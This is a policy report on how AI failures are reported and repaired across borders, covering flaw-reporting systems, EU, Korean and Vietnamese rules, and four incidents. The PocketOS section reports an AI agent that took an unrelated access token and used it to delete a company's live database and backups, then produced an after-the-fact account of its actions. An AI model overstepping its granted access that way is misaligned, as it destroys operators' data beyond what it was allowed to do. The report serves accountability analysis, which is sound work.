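Companies have made some progress on legal protection. Piao and colleagues found that 67% of the policies that mention AI faults offer researchers some protection, compared with 18% of the others. At least 20 companies changed their policies on AI faults in 2024. But only a small minority of companies mention AI, and the protection they have promised mainly helps security researchers.

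Longpre and colleagues examined 12 existing reporting systems, consulted 49 experts and built FLARE-AI, a working demonstration of the standard report. The website accepts every kind of AI flaw. The finder first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The website directs cases involving such material to the proper authorities instead. A report needs only six fields but can have up to 30. The finder can download the report or choose who should receive it.

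A shared system for reporting flaws to many organisations could save a lot of work. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Of the 12 existing systems, one requires four fields and another up to 20, and only three accept anonymous reports. But when the three researchers released a demonstration of their shared system in July 2026, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports from it.

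The CERT Coordination Center is an important recipient of reports from FLARE-AI. Carnegie Mellon University says the center's experts will review them and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators. As an integrator, the Dutch company could receive a warning this way. However, FLARE-AI does not prepare reports for regulators, and its makers leave faults that spread through a supply chain to future work. For now, the Dutch company would have to file its own report under Article 73 and work out which other products use the same model.

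Public incident databases are older and larger, but they mostly record harm after it has happened. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* points out that they lack industry support and often omit the details others need to learn from a case. It also warns against using one system both to learn from failures and to punish them, because companies that fear a fine will report less. That is a reason to keep voluntary flaw reports separate from the compulsory reports under the AI Act.

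The UK's AI Security Institute and National Cyber Security Centre have examined how disclosure could work for AI safeguards in the Institute's *From bugs to bypasses*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that both bodies broadly welcomed OpenAI's and Anthropic's reward programmes for finding ways past these safeguards. This work, too, is about deliberate misuse rather than unfair decisions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that, even for misuse, researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks.

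### Adapting the routine to the recruitment tool

The three companies could adopt the communication part of the security routine almost unchanged. Each would have a contact point, the first report would be private and contain evidence, and the notice to customers would name the affected versions. If an outsider can push an agent beyond its permissions, the companies could also treat that as an ordinary security flaw, with a CVE number and a period of secrecy.

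For the diplomas, they would have to add a written standard and a statistical test. The Dutch company might report that version 12 has scored CVs with foreign diplomas 11 points lower on average since 6 March. It would base this on 300 pairs of invented CVs, which it ran ten times each. It would attach the equivalent figures for version 11 and the two-point limit from its own standard. The US company could repeat the test within a day without seeing any real applicant's data. It should warn its other customers as soon as it has confirmed the result, even if a repair is weeks away.

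The US company might still reply that the model is working as intended and that the Dutch company should adjust its tool. For a security flaw, the CVE Program can publish a record even if the supplier disputes it. No comparable body yet decides whether a model's behaviour is a fault, so the Dutch company would have to rely on its contract, a regulator or the threat of switching suppliers.

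## Who responded in incidents where responsibility was disputed?

In three cross-border cases from 2025, people outside the supply chain exposed the failure, and the organisation whose name was on the product or document did most of the repair. A model provider took visible action in only one of them, when OpenAI cut off a toymaker's access. Nobody seems to have acted because a law on AI required it. In a fourth case, from 2026, which involved only American companies, an AI agent deleted one company's database and the companies disagreed about who was to blame.

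### A teddy bear from Singapore

FoloToy, a company in Singapore, sells Kumma, a $99 teddy bear that talks to children through an AI model. In autumn 2025 the bear used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, though owners could choose another model on a website. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, bought Kumma and three other AI toys to test.

The group published its results on 13 November 2025. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reported that some of the toys would talk about sex in depth or advise a child where to find matches and knives. According to Landymore's *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker*, Kumma had by far the weakest safeguards. It explained how to light a match, and when researchers raised a sexual topic, it went into detail, then asked what they would like to try.

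OpenAI acted within about a day. According to CP24's *Sales of AI enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025), PIRG said on 14 November that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. FoloToy, which had at first promised to withdraw only Kumma, stopped selling all its toys and announced a safety audit of every product.

OpenAI was enforcing its own rules. Its spokesperson told NPR that they forbid any use of its services to exploit, endanger or sexualise people under 18 (Michigan Public, 2025). FoloToy wrote of its pause in sales, "This was not a regulatory requirement. It was a choice" (*Building AI Toys for Families*). US regulators might not have been able to force a recall quickly. Murray and colleagues point out that nearly all US toy recalls are voluntary, and that the Consumer Product Safety Commission does not automatically have the power to order one.

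It is also unclear whether a duty to report serious incidents would have applied, because nobody has documented an injury. The conversations PIRG published were between the bear and adult researchers, though children may well have had similar ones at home. The OECD's *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children*, a machine-written database entry, nevertheless classifies the case as an incident on the grounds that the toy directly harmed children.

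OpenAI told Fox Business, in *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, that it monitors how developers use its models and enforces its rules. But it left FoloToy's access in place until a consumer group bought the company's bear, Kumma, and talked to it. OpenAI's monitoring may have missed the conversations, or flagged them without anybody following up. Much of what Kumma said about sex would be permissible between adults, so a filter would also have had to take into account that the customer made toys.

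### Did the suspension remove the danger or move it?

FoloToy resumed sales on Monday 24 November, ten days after the suspension became public. It described the audit as a full week of review and testing.

Reporters who checked the bear's new model that week came to different conclusions. AFP's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reported that on Thursday FoloToy's website referred to Coze, a chatbot platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reported that the website where owners choose a model listed two versions of OpenAI's new GPT-5.1. Both reports could be correct, because FoloToy offered several models and did not make clear which one the bear used by default. Neither OpenAI nor FoloToy answered when asked whether OpenAI had formally lifted the suspension.

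Even if OpenAI had permanently cut off FoloToy's access, FoloToy could have switched to another supplier. PIRG had also tested Kumma with a model from the French company Mistral, and the bear told researchers where to find knives, pills and matches. Changing suppliers alone would therefore not have removed the danger, and OpenAI would no longer have been able to see or filter the conversations.

Kumma did become safer, though. PIRG retested it and reported in December 2025 that it no longer taught children to light matches or discussed sexual kinks (Harding, 2025, *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*). In tests a year later, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even when they had gone on for some time (Daily Voice, 2026, *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests*).

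The cause of the improvement is less clear. FoloToy credits tighter limits on topics and new safeguards in its own cloud software, which apply whichever model the bear uses. Landymore suspects that most of the improvement came from replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.1. PIRG tested the finished bear, so its results cannot separate the two explanations. The bear should stay safe after the next change of model if FoloToy is right, but the problem could return if Landymore is.

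The suspension probably mainly put pressure on FoloToy, the only company that could repair the Kumma bear as a whole. Even that effect is uncertain, because FoloToy had already agreed to withdraw the bear after the bad publicity.

A family that already owned a Kumma had little way of knowing any of this. PIRG's researchers found it harder in 2026 than in 2025 to tell which model the toy used. Pendley (2026), a trial lawyer who works on children's online safety, asks in *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday* who retests a toy when its maker changes the software, and who tells the families if something goes wrong. Pendley wants the manufacturer to arrange and pay for a new test before any such change reaches children, with help from the model's supplier.

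### Toys whose supplier is hard to find

OpenAI could suspend FoloToy because FoloToy was its customer. It had more trouble acting against Alilo, a Shenzhen company that advertised its talking toy bunny as using GPT-4o mini. When PIRG found that the bunny would also discuss sexual topics, OpenAI told Harding that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no traffic from the company's domain. OpenAI was investigating whether Alilo used its models. Alilo might have bought access through another company or used a different developer's model, so OpenAI had no account to close until it knew more.

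Alilo told NBC News in December 2025 that it was conducting a rigorous review. PIRG, which tested the bunny in both 2025 and 2026, found in 2026 that it again gave sexually explicit answers and that its safeguards weakened as conversations went on. A manufacturer's promise to fix a toy is therefore poor evidence that the toy is safe.

Sometimes no one can identify the manufacturer. In November 2026 a BBC reporter tested a £75 plush toy sold in the UK as My Baby Bunny, for children as young as three. When she asked about the word "sexual", the toy responded as if she had threatened to harm herself and told her to call the emergency services. According to *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026), the BBC asked the website that sold the toy, people in the industry and several possible makers, but could not find out who made it, so nobody could explain or correct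 the answer.

The retailer is then the only company within reach. On 23 November 2026, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys until independent tests showed they were safe, and to warn and refund families who already owned one. *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026) reports that Amazon began removing many of the toys within ten days and announced strict controls on new ones. A retailer can stop selling a toy without knowing which model is inside it. It cannot make toys already sold any safer, but it has the purchase records and could write to the parents.

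### A football match that never took place

On 16 October 2025, Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group decided that supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend their team's match at Aston Villa on 6 November. The group advises the city council on safety at sports grounds. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban.

The police later gave the group a written report to justify their advice. The report stated that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but there had been no such match. An officer or member of staff had got the false information from Microsoft Copilot.

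The police took nearly three months to admit this. The timeline comes mainly from the Home Affairs Committee's parliamentary inquiry report, *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), and a letter by the chief inspector of constabulary, Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 October 2025 | A senior officer writes to the group's chair. The letter contains false claims about disorder at a Maccabi match in Amsterdam, and some of its information comes from an AI search. |
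| 16 October | The group decides to exclude Maccabi's supporters. |
| 24 October | The group considers the matter again, using a longer police report that includes the invented match. |
| 6 November | Aston Villa play Maccabi without away supporters. |
| 1 December | Chief Constable Craig Guildford tells MPs that the reference came from "social media scraping" and denies that it came from AI. |
| 6 January 2026 | Guildford tells MPs that the force does not use AI and that the reference came from a Google search. |
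| 12 January | Guildford writes to the MPs to say that it came from Copilot, and apologises. |
| 14 January | The MPs publish the letter. Cooke's findings come out on the same day. |

The West Ham match that Copilot invented first appeared a week after the decision, so it could not have led to the ban, although some press reports gave that impression. But Copilot may have influenced the decision in other ways. The MPs saw confidential evidence that several of the force's main claims about Amsterdam had also begun with a Copilot query, and the letter of 10 October preceded the decision. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had affected the police's advice and that they had overstated the Maccabi supporters' part in the disorder. If so, the officers were probably less inclined to check an answer that suited their case.

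### Who explained the invented match?

On 1 December, the MPs were already questioning Guildford about the match. The explanation came only when Cooke's inspectors questioned the force and one person there told them clearly that the error was "an AI hallucination". Guildford told the MPs that he had learned of Copilot's role while the force was responding to that inspection.

The MPs accepted that Chief Constable Guildford had not meant to mislead them. Whoever used Copilot had done so without authorisation, and the force's leaders did not know at first. Others in the force knew by 6 January, but nobody told him before he answered questions in Parliament for the second time. The information was within the force all along, so the supply chain did not keep it from him.

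Poor procedures made the error harder to catch. Cooke found that some of the report had not passed through the force's intelligence unit, and that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing it. Anyone could have found the mistake in a minute or two by looking up West Ham's fixtures for that season.

Microsoft said that Copilot combines information from several web sources into one response with links, tells people that they are using AI and encourages them to check the sources. That is a reasonable reply about a football fixture, but it doesn't explain why Copilot produced the match or whether it would do so again. To find out, Microsoft would need at least the exact question, the date and the original answer with its links.

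Local bodies disagreed about who had decided on the ban. The region's elected police and crime commissioner wrote in November 2025 that accountability lay with the advisory group and that the ban was "not a decision of West Midlands Police". Birmingham City Council, in its later reply to the MPs' findings, called the police the "key drivers" of the decision but accepted that it had work to do itself. The MPs agreed with parts of both accounts. Formal responsibility lay with the council, which issues the safety certificate, but the police's advice had been the main reason for the ban, and the advisory group had not challenged it enough.

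### What the police could still repair

The force could correct the record, but the supporters had already missed the match. Guildford left in January. His temporary successor, Scott Green, accepted Cooke's findings and suspended the use of Copilot, according to Particle.news' *West Midlands Police Halts Copilot and Unveils Operation Strive After Fan‑Ban Failings*. Green also met members of Birmingham's Jewish community to apologise.

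These responses arose from the duty of any British police force to answer to inspectors, elected representatives and a complaints body. The EU AI Act does not apply in the UK, and Microsoft was not under investigation. Cooke's list of interviewees includes police commanders from two countries, a council official and an Israeli diplomat, but nobody from Microsoft.

The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) announced in August 2026 that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a member of staff. The inquiry covers the invented match among other matters, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Former West Midlands Police chief investigated for ‘gross misconduct’* (2026). In October the IOPC was also investigating a senior detective in Derbyshire who allegedly used Copilot to make decisions in criminal cases, as TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly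 using Microsoft Copilot* reports. In both inquiries, the IOPC is examining how police staff used the tool rather than the tool's faults. This fits its remit, but it leaves open whether any British authority would ask Microsoft to explain a fault in Copilot.

### Deloitte Australia's invented references

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system that helps penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department published the report in July 2025.

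Christopher Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, became suspicious when he saw that the report credited a colleague with a book outside her field. The book did not exist. The report also contained other invented references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. The Australian Financial Review made the errors public in August.

The department put a corrected version online at the beginning of October. Unlike the first version, it disclosed that Deloitte had used a tool that ran on Microsoft Azure and was based on the American model GPT-4o. The department held the licence, and the tool ran in the department's Azure account. If logs of the model's output existed, the department could probably have obtained them more easily than OpenAI could.

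Deloitte corrected the references but did not publicly confirm that the model had invented them. The department confirmed that some references and footnotes were wrong, but maintained that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. A language model is by far the most likely source of the errors, because such models are known to invent books and attribute them to real academics. The public learned which model Deloitte had used, but not which passages the model had written.

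Rudge was not satisfied with the corrections. In some places Deloitte had replaced one invented reference with several real ones, which suggested to Rudge that the original claim had not rested on any particular source. The objection is serious because a new footnote is enough only if the writer drew the claim from a real source and cited it wrongly. If a model produced the claim and the reference together, somebody has to check the claim as well.

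The department confirmed that Deloitte would repay the final instalment of its fee, but the repayment did not show which of the report's conclusions readers could still rely on. The department and the press pushed Deloitte to correct the report, and the contract presumably gave the department some leverage. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI visibly took part in the response.

Rudge could read the report because Deloitte's client, a government department, had published it. If a private company had commissioned the same review, probably only its staff would have seen the references.

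### An agent that deleted a customer's database

In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, said that an AI agent had deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. PocketOS is a US company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent ran in Anysphere's Cursor and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the cloud company Railway stored the data. The case was domestic, so the confusion over responsibility did not arise from the companies being in different countries.

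The agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login details. It found an access token, a kind of password for software, in an unrelated file and used the token to send Railway a command that deleted the storage volume. This also deleted the latest backups, which were on the same volume.

Crane blamed two of the suppliers, Cursor and Railway. Cursor's advertised safeguards against destructive commands had not worked. Railway had accepted the command without asking for confirmation, and the token used to send it was one that Crane's company, PocketOS, had created for managing web addresses, without knowing it could delete data. Crane also stressed that PocketOS had been using one of the best models on the market, so the usual advice to buy a better one did not apply.

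Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, described the event as a customer's AI using a token with full permissions. But Cooper acknowledged that the command had gone through an old part of Railway's system that lacked the company's usual delay on deletions. Many programmers blamed Crane for leaving such a token where an agent could read it and for keeping no recent backup elsewhere.

All of these criticisms seem fair. Anthropic could have trained the model to stop and ask, Anysphere could have blocked the command, PocketOS could have restricted the token, and Railway could have delayed the deletion. Any one of these measures would probably have saved the database.

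Railway recovered the data within days and added the missing delay. It was the only company that could do either. The delay also protects customers against other companies' agents and tired employees, which correcting one model would not do.

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data, it generated a list of the safety rules it had broken, which newspapers called a confession. Railway's record of the command and Cursor's record of the session are better evidence, because a model can generate a plausible account of its behaviour whether or not the account is accurate.

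### The four responses compared

| | Kumma | West Midlands Police | Deloitte Australia | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Countries** | US model, Singapore toymaker, US testers | US assistant, UK police | US model and cloud, Australian client and consultants | US only |
| **Who found the failure?** | PIRG, a consumer group | MPs questioned the match, and a person in the force told inspectors about Copilot | A university researcher | The customer |
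| **Who stopped it?** | OpenAI suspended FoloToy, and FoloToy halted sales | The acting chief constable suspended Copilot, long after the match | The department replaced the report | Nobody could in nine seconds |
| **Who explained it?** | FoloToy, in general terms | The chief constable, after two wrong explanations | Deloitte named the model but not the cause of the errors | The customer and Railway, with different emphases |
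| **Who repaired it?** | FoloToy | The police corrected the record but could not undo the ban | Deloitte | Railway |
| **What duty compelled them?** | OpenAI enforced its own policies, and FoloToy called its pause a choice | The police had to answer to Parliament and inspectors | Probably the contract | Probably none beyond the contracts |

In the three cross-border cases, neither OpenAI nor Microsoft publicly explained why its model had failed. This did little to delay the repairs to Kumma and the two documents, because FoloToy could add its own safeguards, and the police and Deloitte could correct a text without understanding the model. Repair would be harder for the Dutch company in the recruitment case, which needs to know what changed in the model before it can trust the tool again.

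Four cases are far too few to show who usually responds, and these four are unrepresentative because all of them became public. A fault that a model provider notices and quietly repairs with its customer does not make the news. Outsiders may therefore find a smaller share of failures than this table suggests, and model providers may do more of the repair.

The failures were also unusually easy to recognise. Nobody needs statistical analysis to see the problem in a recording of a teddy bear discussing bondage, and a reader can look up a football match or a book. The unfair rejections in the Belgian case would be much harder to spot, and could continue for months without producing a case to include in the table.

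## What can a country do when the foreign provider does not respond?

A country can demand information from a foreign provider, order it to correct a fault, ban its product and finally block access to it. None of these steps lets an official repair a model whose weights and engineers are abroad. If the provider still does nothing, the authorities can turn to the local companies that sell or use the model, which they can inspect and fine like any other business.

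In the Belgian case the seller is Dutch, so EU authorities can already reach it. To see how the rules apply to companies outside the EU, suppose instead that a Canadian company with no office there sells the recruitment tool, which still runs on the US company's model.

### A representative inside the EU

The first tool is a compulsory local contact. The EU AI Act requires foreign providers to appoint an authorised representative, by written mandate, before they enter the EU market. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 82*, the aim is that someone established in the EU can always give authorities the information they need about an AI system's compliance. The rule is in the European Commission's *Article 22* for high-risk systems and in Article 54, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, for general-purpose models.

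| | Article 22 | Article 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must appoint a representative | Foreign providers of high-risk AI systems | Foreign providers of general-purpose models |
| Start date | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system | 2 August 2025 |
| What the representative keeps for 10 years | Technical documentation, the declaration of conformity and the provider's contact details | Technical documentation and the provider's contact details |
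| What it must do on a reasoned request | Give authorities the information they need, including logs that the provider controls, and cooperate in reducing risks | Give the AI Office the information it needs, and cooperate with the AI Office and national authorities |
| Exemption | None for open-source systems | Some open-source models |

Authorities can write to the representative instead of the provider. Once Article 22 applies, the Belgian authority could ask the Canadian company's representative for the tool's logs. It could also write to the US company's representative, because Article 54 covers cooperation on models built into another company's product. Neither article entitles the employer or the rejected applicants to an answer.

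A representative can hand over documents and pass on messages, but it usually cannot roll back a model. The provider must enable the representative to do its job, but a provider that ignores the authorities may ignore its representative too.

Both articles require the representative to end its mandate if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, and to tell the authorities why (for a model, the AI Office). This gives the authorities a warning from somebody who has seen the provider's documents, but it also removes their local contact when they need one. Friedl (2025) notes that representatives can themselves be fined, which gives them a good reason to leave early.

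A provider still has its duties if it loses its representative. For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 83* treats not having a representative as a breach in itself. The authority sets a deadline for correcting the breach and can then restrict the product or take it off the market, without first having to prove that the product harmed anyone.

The exemption in Article 54 covers models under a free and open-source licence that lets people use, modify and distribute them. The maker must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Models with systemic risk do not qualify. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and models under those licences may not qualify either. If a small open model does qualify, there may be nobody in the EU to contact except the companies that use it.

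### South Korea's domestic representative

South Korea's AI act took effect on 22 January 2026. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government summary, explains that a foreign company with no address or office in Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it meets one of these conditions:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
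- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the previous year
- an earlier fine for disobeying an order from the science ministry

IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* criticizes these thresholds for sparing all but the largest technology companies. That seems exaggerated, since $6.6 million in AI revenue does not make a company one of the largest. But the rule does leave out small foreign suppliers, which may be the hardest to reach after a failure.

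According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), the representative has three tasks. It submits the results of safety measures for the largest AI systems, asks the ministry whether a system counts as "high-impact", and supports the safety measures that high-impact systems need. None of these tasks requires it to report a particular incident. The act requires operators of the largest systems to monitor and respond to "safety accidents", but the ministry can learn how a company prepares for a failure without being told that one has happened.

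If the representative breaks the rules, Korean law treats the violation as the foreign company's own, as Chambers explains. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), or 0.003% of annual revenue for a company at the trillion-won threshold. The ministry has also promised a grace period of at least a year in which it won't investigate or fine anyone, except in serious cases such as deaths or human rights violations.

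The weak penalty may help explain the slow start. In spring 2026 Son, a reporter for the Korean news site DigitalToday, found that Anthropic was the only foreign AI company to have reported a representative to the ministry. A ministry official said the duty already applied, even though punishment was on hold. The official added that companies worried less about the fine than about how complying would affect their contracts and their position under international law.

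The Korean act would also do little for the rejected applicants. *Challenges in Korea's AI Framework Act* (Park, 2026) explains that the ministry's guidance treats an employer that uses a hiring tool as a "user" whom the act protects. An applicant is an "affected person", and the duties to protect users do not cover affected persons. The guidance also counts hiring as high-impact only when it is fully automated, so a tool that leaves the final decision to a recruiter probably does not qualify. Park has campaigned to amend the act, but the ministry's definitions support the criticism.

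### Vietnam divides the work

Vietnam's AI law has been in force since 1 March 2026, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam's new Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The law distinguishes between developers, providers and deployers. In the translation by Báo Chính phủ, the government's news site, a developer is anyone who builds, trains, tests or fine-tunes all or part of a model or system and directly controls its methods, training data or parameters. A provider supplies the system under its own name, and a deployer uses it professionally.

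The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also divides responsibility for responding to a serious incident. Developers and providers must urgently fix, suspend or withdraw the system and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record the incident, report it promptly and cooperate in fixing the system. Foreign providers of high-risk systems need a contact point in Vietnam, and some need a commercial presence or an authorised representative there.

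If the recruitment tool failed in Vietnam, the US company, as the developer, would therefore probably have a duty to act. It has no such duty under the EU's Article 73. A local firm that downloaded and fine-tuned an open model would also be a developer, which makes sense because it could retrain its copy. But developers and providers have the same task, so each could still wait for the other to act.

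### Demanding information

The provider may have a representative but send only vague answers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), a general law on product checks, lets market surveillance authorities demand documents and data wherever a company stores them. They can also demand supply chain details, which would show the Belgian authority whose model the Canadian tool uses.

Authorities can buy a product under a false identity and take it apart. An official could subscribe to the recruitment tool as an ordinary employer and test it with pairs of invented CVs. The official could then confirm the fault, but not its cause, without help from Canada or the US.

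The AI Office has similar powers over the AI systems it supervises, such as a recruitment tool that the US company had built itself. It can order a company to preserve its data and documents, which would help if the old version of the model was about to disappear. Under the EU's July 2026 amendments, it can also charge a company for each day it ignores a binding request. The maximum is 5% of average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million a day for a company with a turnover of €20 billion a year.

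However, its inspectors can enter only premises in the EU, and a penalty is hard to collect from a company with no money or business in Europe.

### DeepSeek's answers to Italy and South Korea

On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot which personal data they collected and where they kept it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante called the reply completely insufficient, ordered the companies to stop processing Italian users' data immediately, and opened an investigation. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

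DeepSeek did respond to South Korea's privacy regulator, which wrote to it on 31 January. It appointed a local representative on 10 February and admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law. On 15 February it suspended new downloads, but existing users could keep using the app. In April the regulator announced that DeepSeek had sent user data to companies in China and the US without the users' consent. DeepSeek stopped sending what users typed to one of those companies, a ByteDance affiliate, and downloads resumed on 28 April.

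Korea got a contact, some answers and a change in how DeepSeek handled data within three months. Italy restricted the service faster but got no cooperation at first. DeepSeek appointed a representative in Korea only after the regulator had written to it, so having a representative does not explain Korea's success. The Korean regulator also left the company a fairly clear way back into the market.

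DeepSeek later became more cooperative in Italy too. In June 2025 the country's competition authority opened a case over whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its chatbot's answers could be false. DeepSeek offered to improve the warnings, and in January 2026 the authority announced that it had made those commitments binding and closed the case. This second case was closer to a failure of the model itself, but the remedy was mainly a better warning.

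### Orders to correct or withdraw

Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, a national authority checks whether an AI system that endangers health, safety or fundamental rights complies with the Act. If it does not, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. The company must do this for every affected system it has supplied in the EU, so an order from Belgium should also protect applicants in France.

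Before issuing the order, the authority must normally give the company at least 10 working days to state its case. If the matter is urgent, it can issue the order first and hear the company afterwards.

Suppose the Belgian authority establishes a breach on Thursday 23 March 2028, less than three weeks after the update. An urgent order issued that day could give the Canadian company until 13 April. If a hearing came first, the deadline could be at the end of April. Employers should switch the tool off long before then, but those who haven't noticed the fault may keep using it.

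The general product law also lets the authority order the company to warn end users who are at risk, and requires the authority to publish information it considers relevant to protecting them. Many employers may first learn of the fault from that warning.

If the company ignores the order, the authority can ban the tool on the Belgian market or have it withdrawn. It must notify the Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object. If nobody objects, the ban counts as justified and the other countries must take suitable measures too. The objection period is 30 days for practices the Act prohibits.

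According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 79*, this procedure applies from 2 August 2026. But recruitment tools now on sale do not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements, so an authority would have little in the Act to enforce against them.

The Belgian authority cannot order the US company to withdraw its model. Only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and *Article 93* of the EU AI Act allows it to request that a provider reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission would be unlikely to request a withdrawal over foreign diplomas, because that would stop thousands of products unrelated to recruitment. It would probably start with the talks that the article allows.

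### Blocking, and what changed at Grok

EU product law treats blocking as a last resort. An authority must find a serious risk that it cannot remove by other means. It then has to ask for the online content to be removed or for users to be warned, and only after that can it make internet companies restrict access. Other countries have used blocking much sooner.

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by X's owner xAI, to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images. Most of the victims were women, and some were children. Several authorities acted within days of one another.

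| Date in 2026 | What authorities did | What X and xAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 8 January | Malaysia's communications regulator demanded safeguards | X's replies relied mainly on users to report images |
| 8 January | The European Commission ordered X to keep its records about Grok | |
| 9 January | | X limited Grok's image tools in replies on X to paying subscribers |
| 10 and 11 January | Indonesia blocked Grok, followed by Malaysia | |
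| 12 January | The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X | |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opened an investigation | X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and that it would block the generation of such images in places where they are illegal |
| 23 January | Malaysia lifted its block | X had added safeguards |
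| 26 January | The Commission opened a formal investigation into X | |
| 1 February | Indonesia lifted its block, on conditions | X had sent a written list of its measures |

The main change came four days after Indonesia's block, two days after Ofcom opened its case and on the same day as California's announcement. The British government was also preparing to enforce a new criminal offence of creating such images. Nobody outside the company can say which of these mattered most. The subscription limit came before either block, so they cannot have caused it.

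X's limit on editing images covered all users of Grok's account on X, but its block on generating them depended on local law, so people in countries without a suitable law got less protection. Reuters reporters who tested Grok after the changes were announced could still get sexualised images, sometimes even after telling it that the person had not agreed.

People could easily get round the blocks with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. The blocks probably worked mainly by putting pressure on X, which had to negotiate to get them lifted. Indonesia and Malaysia got promises within weeks. The British and EU investigations were slower, but those authorities could demand internal documents and impose large fines.

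In January the European Commission was using the EU's law on online platforms. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has also banned AI systems that make such images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended to make them, as well as systems that lack reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and repeatedly produce them. The AI Office is responsible for enforcing the ban against Grok on X, because X is a very large platform.

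Grok was a relatively simple target because the same group controlled the model, the chatbot and the platform. Blocking the Canadian company's website would stop the recruitment tool in Belgium, but it would not directly pressure the US company to repair its model.

### Copies that are already in the country

A block on DeepSeek's app has no effect on a copy of its model running on an Italian company's own server. The Garante's order concerned data that the two Chinese companies collected, and a local copy does not have to send them any. The Italian company remains responsible for what it does with the copy.

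Blocking can even make a local copy harder to maintain. If the block covers the maker's download page, users may miss warnings and corrected versions. They can often find the files on another platform, but then have to check that the files are genuine.

To stop the use of downloaded copies of a model, an authority has to find the companies that run them. There is no register of downloads, but the authority can ask software sellers which models they use. It can then treat each seller as the provider of its own system and order it to correct or withdraw the product. This is slow, but it is more likely to lead to a repair than writing to the developer in China, because a company that has the weights can retrain or replace the model.

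A block that covers the API, by contrast, cuts off every customer who relies on it, including those whose products work well. An order that forbids employers to use one version of a model to rank applicants would do far less damage. Employers could go back to reading CVs while a hospital kept using the same model to summarise letters.

Authorities can also put pressure on other local businesses and on public bodies. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content after the company did not act on a request to comply or withdraw the app. Apple and Google then had to decide whether to remove it. Australia banned DeepSeek from federal government systems in February 2025. A government can impose such a ban without the provider's cooperation, but the ban protects only the government's own work.

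### What authorities tell one another

EU law makes much of this exchange compulsory. A national authority that bans an AI system under Article 79 must tell the Commission and the other countries which system it is, where it comes from, what is wrong with it and who is in its supply chain. A notice about the Canadian tool could therefore name the US model, and other authorities could look for other products that use that model.

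A national authority may also need help from the AI Office, for instance if the US company had sold the tool itself. The authority can ask the Office to investigate, but must give reasons and send the request through its country's single contact point. The Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. According to Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), most countries were still missing from the Commission's list of contact points in March 2026. They will need to be on it before they can use this procedure properly.

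An equality body investigating discrimination against the applicants also has a right to information, and can ask the market surveillance authority for the documents it needs. The authority must request them from the provider or deployer if necessary, so the equality body does not have to contact a company in Canada itself.

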